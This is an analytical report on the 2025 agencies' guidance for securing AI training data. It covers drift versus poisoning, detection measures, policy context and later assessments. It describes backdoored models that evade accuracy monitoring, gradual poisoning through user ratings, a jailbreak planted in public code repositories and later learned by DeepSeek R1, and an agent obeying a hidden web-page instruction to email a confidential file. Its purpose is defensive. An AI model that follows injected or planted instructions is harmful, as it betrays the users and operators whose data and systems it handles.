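The agencies give three causes of data drift, which occurs when the data a model receives changes but the model does not. A system that supplies the data may change, for instance by switching from miles to kilometres. A new kind of data may appear, such as a type of malware that an antivirus program has not processed before. Or the meaning of the data may change. After a merger, for example, employees may open unfamiliar files for good reasons, and a security system may wrongly flag this as an intrusion.

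The remedies are to monitor inputs and outputs, correct errors in the data, retrain regularly on recent data and combine several models. The agencies also recommend comparing the distribution of the training data with that of newer data. They don't name a measure, but a common one is the population stability index (PSI). The operator sorts the data into categories and calculates

PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a/e),

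where e is a category's expected share, usually from the training data, and a is its actual share now. Suppose half of a rail operator's training photographs came from drones and half from handheld cameras, and drones now supply 80%. The drone category contributes (0.8 − 0.5) × ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.14, and the handheld category contributes (0.2 − 0.5) × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.27. The total, before rounding, is 0.42. By a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.25 is a large change.

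The index shows that the mix has changed, but not why or whether it matters. If the model reads both kinds of photograph equally well, its accuracy may not change. The index can also miss a small but dangerous change. If inputs with a backdoor's trigger rose from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the index would be only about 0.0005, even if the operator knew the trigger and gave it its own category.

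Accuracy has the opposite weakness, because it can hold steady while the inputs change. The agencies advise watching both in healthcare, citing *Empirical Data Drift Detection Experiments on Real-World Medical Image Data* (2024), in which Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues tested drift detectors on X-rays, including some from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. They found that a model's performance alone was a poor guide to whether the data had drifted, but that the detectors' success depended heavily on the number of images and the patients' characteristics.

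### Does abrupt change suggest an attack?

According to the agencies, slow, gradual changes are more likely to be drift than poisoning, while abrupt, dramatic ones are more likely to mean that someone is trying to compromise the model, because attackers often want quick, large effects.

The guidance's own examples of drift fit the rule badly because the changes can be sudden. When a supplier switches from miles to kilometres, a reading of 60 becomes 97 overnight. A merger can change who opens which files on the day the two networks connect, and a new type of malware can spread within hours.

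A backdoor may cause no visible change of either kind. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. An operator monitoring ordinary accuracy would see no sign of the backdoor until someone used the trigger.

Poisoning can also be gradual. If a system learns from user ratings, an attacker could submit a few misleading ones each week so that each retraining shifts the model slightly. Regular retraining on recent data, the agencies' main remedy for drift, would then help the attacker unless the operator also checked each new batch, as the agencies recommend.

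Whether a change looks abrupt depends partly on how the operator measures it. Suppose the drone share rises by one percentage point a week for 30 weeks, from 50% to 80%. Comparing each week with the one before never gives a PSI above 0.001, but comparing the final week with the training data gives 0.42.

The obvious reply is that the agencies wrote only "more likely", so a few exceptions don't refute them. That is fair, but the phrase can mean two things. Suppose, purely for illustration, that attackers cause 1 in 100 of the changes an operator notices, and that 80% of attacks are abrupt compared with 20% of ordinary changes. The probability that an abrupt change is an attack is then

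(0.8 × 0.01) / (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.99) ≈ 4%.

An attack is four times as likely once the change is known to be abrupt, but 96% of abrupt changes still have innocent causes. It is therefore reasonable to use the rule to decide what to investigate sooner, but not to diagnose an attack. Using it to dismiss gradual changes is riskier, because mistaking slow poisoning for drift can lead an operator to retrain on poisoned data, whereas mistaking a change of units for an attack only wastes a few hours of work.

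Other evidence separates the cases better than speed does:

| Check | Suggests drift or an ordinary fault | Suggests an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Run the current model and an older saved copy on the same trusted test set | Scores match, so the live data has probably changed | The newer copy does worse, and the loss traces to a few added records |
| Look for an outside cause | A software update, new equipment or real event fits the timing | No known event fits |
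| Compare sources | Independent sources change together | The change comes from one account or a group of linked accounts |
| Examine the errors | They follow a general pattern, such as every distance being 1.6 times too large | They share an odd feature or benefit a particular person |
| Check hashes and access logs | Stored data is unchanged, or an authorised edit explains the difference | Someone altered records without authority |

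None of these checks is conclusive. A backdoored model can match its older copy on every ordinary test, and data from a single source can change for innocent reasons, as when the supplier switched to kilometres. An operator who suspects one batch of data can retrain the model without it and see whether the problem disappears. If it does, that shows the batch was responsible, but not that anyone meant harm.

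The operator should save the model, recent inputs and access logs before correcting or retraining anything, because the usual remedies for drift can overwrite evidence of an attack.

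## The guidance's place in national AI security policy

The guidance is advice, so an organisation can ignore it without breaking any rule, unless a law or contract separately requires the same practice. A standard sets requirements precise enough for someone to test whether a product or organisation meets them, and it is voluntary unless a law or contract demands it. A binding rule is one that somebody can enforce, such as a regulator that can impose a fine or a customer that can cancel a contract.

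The guidance is advisory. NSA and its partners call their measures "recommended practical steps" and offer the document "as is", without warranties. *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA's alert announcing the release, only encourages the intended readers to review it. Some passages of the guidance use the word "must", such as the statement that organisations using third-party data "must take appropriate measures" against compromise, but the agencies attach no inspections or penalties.

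Much of the guidance is also too loose to serve as a standard. The agencies tell organisations to use only authoritative sources "to the extent possible", and two auditors could easily disagree about whether a company had done so. Other parts are easier to test, since a laboratory can check a storage device against FIPS 140-3 and an auditor can check whether the original version of a dataset has a valid signature.

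### How advice can become binding

The simplest way to make the guidance's practices binding is through a contract. For example, a rail operator buying a model that inspects bridges could require the supplier to provide a hash and a signature for every training image, and reserve the right to reject any batch containing a file that fails the check. Once the supplier signs, it has to follow practices 2 and 3, which are otherwise voluntary. The operator would still have to settle details that the agencies leave open, such as who runs the check and how soon the supplier must replace a bad file.

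Governments can do the same for many suppliers at once through procurement policy. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) describes an April 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget on buying AI. The memorandum supports contract terms for continued testing and monitoring after purchase and performance standards that a new version of a model must meet before deployment. A company that refused such terms would lose the sale.

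A legislature or regulator could also write a recommended practice into law or cite the guidance in a rule. Even if neither did, a court deciding whether a company took reasonable care might consider what government agencies had publicly advised. The "as is" notice wouldn't prevent this, because it covers only the agencies' promises to readers and doesn't change readers' duties to other people.

Some organisations already have to follow parts of the guidance for other reasons. For example, a hospital with a legal duty to encrypt patient records must still encrypt them when it copies them into a training set.

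In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) propose a programme in which government-organised teams would try to compromise the systems of leading AI developers. It would start with one or two volunteers, and two or three more companies could join in the second year. By the third year, participation could become mandatory for developers that have federal contracts above a certain value or are designated as critical infrastructure. This schedule would give companies time to improve their security before they had to take part.

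### Earlier joint documents

The agencies present the 2025 guidance as building on *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, from April 2024, and covering data in more detail. They also cite *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and others published in 2023, when discussing how to track provenance, check data regularly and monitor a system's inputs and outputs. Their account of content credentials comes from an NSA-led paper of January 2025.

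The 2025 document mostly adds detail about what can go wrong with training data. It distinguishes attacks on lists of links, for which it gives prices, from attacks on snapshots, and it assigns separate tasks to curators and data consumers. This detail makes it more useful to someone assembling a dataset than a general instruction to secure the supply chain.

### The later supply chain guidance

Australia's cyber agency led the follow-up that overlaps most with the May 2025 guidance. New Zealand's NCSC publishes it as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, which refers readers to the earlier guidance for conventional data security. Agencies from Japan, South Korea and Singapore joined this time, as did the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, so all five members of the Five Eyes took part. The NSA is the only American agency named as a partner, although CISA and the FBI also helped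 write the earlier guidance.

The supply chain guidance covers models, software, hardware and outside services as well as data. On data, it repeats much of the earlier advice, including sanitisation, trusted sources, hashes and signatures, but it differs in several ways:

| Subject | May 2025 guidance | Supply chain guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Data arriving from outside | Verify it before ingestion, sign it, and don't store suspicious data | Hold it on isolated systems, scan it, and move it only after it passes |
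| Poor or biased data | Treated under maliciously modified data | Listed separately and marked as not an intentional attack |
| Several models used together | The sound majority outvotes a poisoned model | Disagreement prompts developers to investigate |
| Training data leaking from a model | Mentioned briefly, with anonymisation as a remedy | A risk of its own, with three named types of attack |
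| Suppliers | Seek a certificate that data is free from known compromise | Also put security duties in contracts and require incident reports |

Quarantining suspicious files is better than deleting them on arrival, which may destroy the evidence of who sent them and what they were meant to do. Staff can examine the files on an isolated system without exposing the rest of the network. However, quarantine won't reveal poisoned data that the scanner can't recognise.

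The newer advice on using several models is also more cautious, since models that share a poisoned source can outvote an uncompromised one. Agreement among models is weak evidence that none has been compromised, because a backdoored model usually gives the same answers as the others until someone uses the trigger.

The agencies are less careful about synthetic data. They prefer real data because generated data can introduce bias, but suggest synthetic substitutes when the real data is sensitive. They don't mention there that a model trained on synthetic data can pick up the generating model's traits through subliminal learning. Banerjee and Aarne address this by recommending that developers record which model generated each sample. A hospital that replaced patient records with synthetic ones would then know which training examples to withdraw if the generating model turned out to be compromised.

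In a case study, NCSC-NZ and its partners write that joint reporting on AI data security "confirmed" that adversaries are already poisoning training data. The May 2025 guidance is a weak source for this claim. It states in general terms that malicious actors use data poisoning but describes no incident, and the study behind its warnings about web-scale datasets found no clear case of a malicious domain takeover.

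Banerjee and Aarne provide better evidence. They report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories, which the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 then learned from. Users could exploit the planted text to get around the model's safety restrictions. This demonstration by one person shows that such an attack can work on a widely used model, but not how often hostile groups attempt one.

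### The guidance and US policy

The agencies cite one presidential order, Executive Order 14179 of January 2025, in their discussion of statistical bias. They say it "mandates" that US government entities develop AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". That phrase comes from the order's opening statement of purpose, not from its instructions to officials. It also concerns a different problem from statistical bias, which can occur without any ideology, as when a model misjudges rural insurance claims.

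The White House's AI Action Plan is closer to the guidance's main concerns. It proposes an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, through which organisations would exchange warnings about AI security threats. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, working with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the Office of the National Cyber Director.

Such a centre could make the guidance's checks more useful. If a power company found that a downloaded dataset contained files from a hijacked domain, it could warn every other company that used the same dataset. Without a shared channel, each would have to discover the problem alone. The guidance lists government contacts, but a report to one agency doesn't necessarily reach other users of the data.

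Banerjee and Aarne object that the proposed centre would serve critical infrastructure sectors that use AI but leave out the companies that develop the most advanced models. They want it to include developers and data centre operators. Their case is strong on data poisoning, because a developer may be the only party that can trace a backdoor to its training data. They also warn that rivals could hesitate to share information about such attacks because existing antitrust protections may not cover it. They want the department to establish explicit legal protection.

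They make a further proposal that would fill a gap in the guidance. NIST would write voluntary standards for leading developers, with three levels of protection matched to the attacker:

- The first would protect against insiders and criminal groups with about ten experienced people and up to $1 million.
- The second would protect against operations by many foreign intelligence agencies, with about 100 people and up to $10 million.
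- The third would protect against the most capable states, which might assign 1,000 people and nearly $1 billion.

The May 2025 guidance has no comparable scale of security levels. It gives every organisation, from a small charity to an intelligence agency, the same ten practices and leaves each to decide how far to take them. This keeps the document short, but a buyer can't ask a supplier which level it has reached. But the cheapest attack the agencies describe costs $60, so many organisations have basic security work to do before the differences between levels matter.

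Banerjee and Aarne also argue that no existing framework for AI integrity provides concrete defensive guidance. This is too strong for training data, since the agencies give fairly concrete instructions on hashes, signatures and provenance records. The claim is fairer for protecting a model while it trains, when its parameters change constantly and there is no fixed file to compare it with.

### How researchers have assessed it

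Lugo and Davis examined whether US defence purchasing policy gives officials enough direction to buy AI. They devised a hypothetical programme that combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. They worked through the planning documents that officials would have to produce for it and looked for relevant instructions in existing policy. For comparison, they did the same with an ordinary flight-planning program.

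They rated policy on five subjects as explicit, partial or absent. It was explicit on testing and partial on the other four: data governance, cybersecurity and traceability, maintenance over time, and human oversight. Existing policy told officials to protect data from theft and negotiate the rights to use it, but didn't specify what they should record about its origin, labelling or versions. It also didn't clearly require a record linking each released model to the data and settings that produced it. After a targeting failure, officials might therefore be unable to tell whether the cause was poisoned data or a software fault. The flight-planning program didn't have this problem, because its data came from established sources with known owners.

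The May 2025 guidance isn't among the 20 principal policy documents that Lugo and Davis list. Including it might have improved the rating for traceability, since they accepted supplementary guidance as well as formal instructions, and the agencies call for signed records of where data came from and how it changed. It would have improved the maintenance rating less, because Lugo and Davis wanted clear triggers for retraining and the agencies leave the timing of checks to each organisation.

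The ratings are one person's judgement, because the only one of the two researchers with direct experience of defence purchasing did all the coding. The study covers planning for a hypothetical programme, and its list of documents dates from November 2025. The study identifies a plausible weakness in written policy but can't show how real programmes handle their data, or what the department has required since then.

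Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) assessed the guidance and 15 other security frameworks in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*. The paper covers groups of AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks with little supervision. The researchers used generative AI to suggest about 1,700 possible threats, had a certified specialist review them, and organised the results into 193 main items. They scored each framework against every item on a three-point scale.

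The guidance received the top score for attacks on learning and training data. It scored moderately on several related subjects, such as poisoned databases that agents consult, but did not cover what agents do at run time. Even a perfect record of the training data wouldn't stop an agent from following a hidden instruction on a web page to email a confidential file, because the page was never part of that data. The later supply chain guidance acknowledges this type of attack, in which a model treats data as an instruction.

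OWASP's framework had the highest overall score, 65.3%, yet Nguyen and colleagues also report that no framework covered a majority of any category. The 65.3% is probably an average score of 1.96 out of a possible 3. If the lowest possible score is 1, a framework that ignored every threat would still get 33%, and OWASP's score would be only 48% of the way from the lowest to the highest.

The list of threats is also open to doubt. Crew Scaler, a small organisation still awaiting non-profit status, produced the study, and much of the list began as AI output. The researchers deliberately chose threats that set groups of agents apart from single models, which puts a document about data security at a disadvantage. They also scored whether a framework addresses a threat, not whether its remedy works. The agencies' advice to outnumber poisoned examples with clean ones therefore counts as coverage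 of poisoning, even though later experiments found that it often fails against backdoors.

### Signs of adoption

In June 2025 the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine summarised the data security guidance in *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), and the agencies behind the supply chain guidance direct organisations to the data security guidance. Neither these publications nor the two academic assessments, which examined documents rather than company practice, show that any company has changed how it handles data.

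Adoption would be hard to measure because the agencies don't ask organisations to report what they have done, and most of the ten practices are established security measures. A company that encrypts its training data in 2026 may have been encrypting everything for years. Even the practices more specific to AI didn't originate with the guidance; LAION, for example, published its hashes well before it came out.

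A more informative test would be to repeat the 2022 experiment with lapsed domains and measure what share of downloaders now check the hashes. A sharp rise since May 2025 would be evidence of better practice, though showing that the guidance caused it would require interviews or company records.
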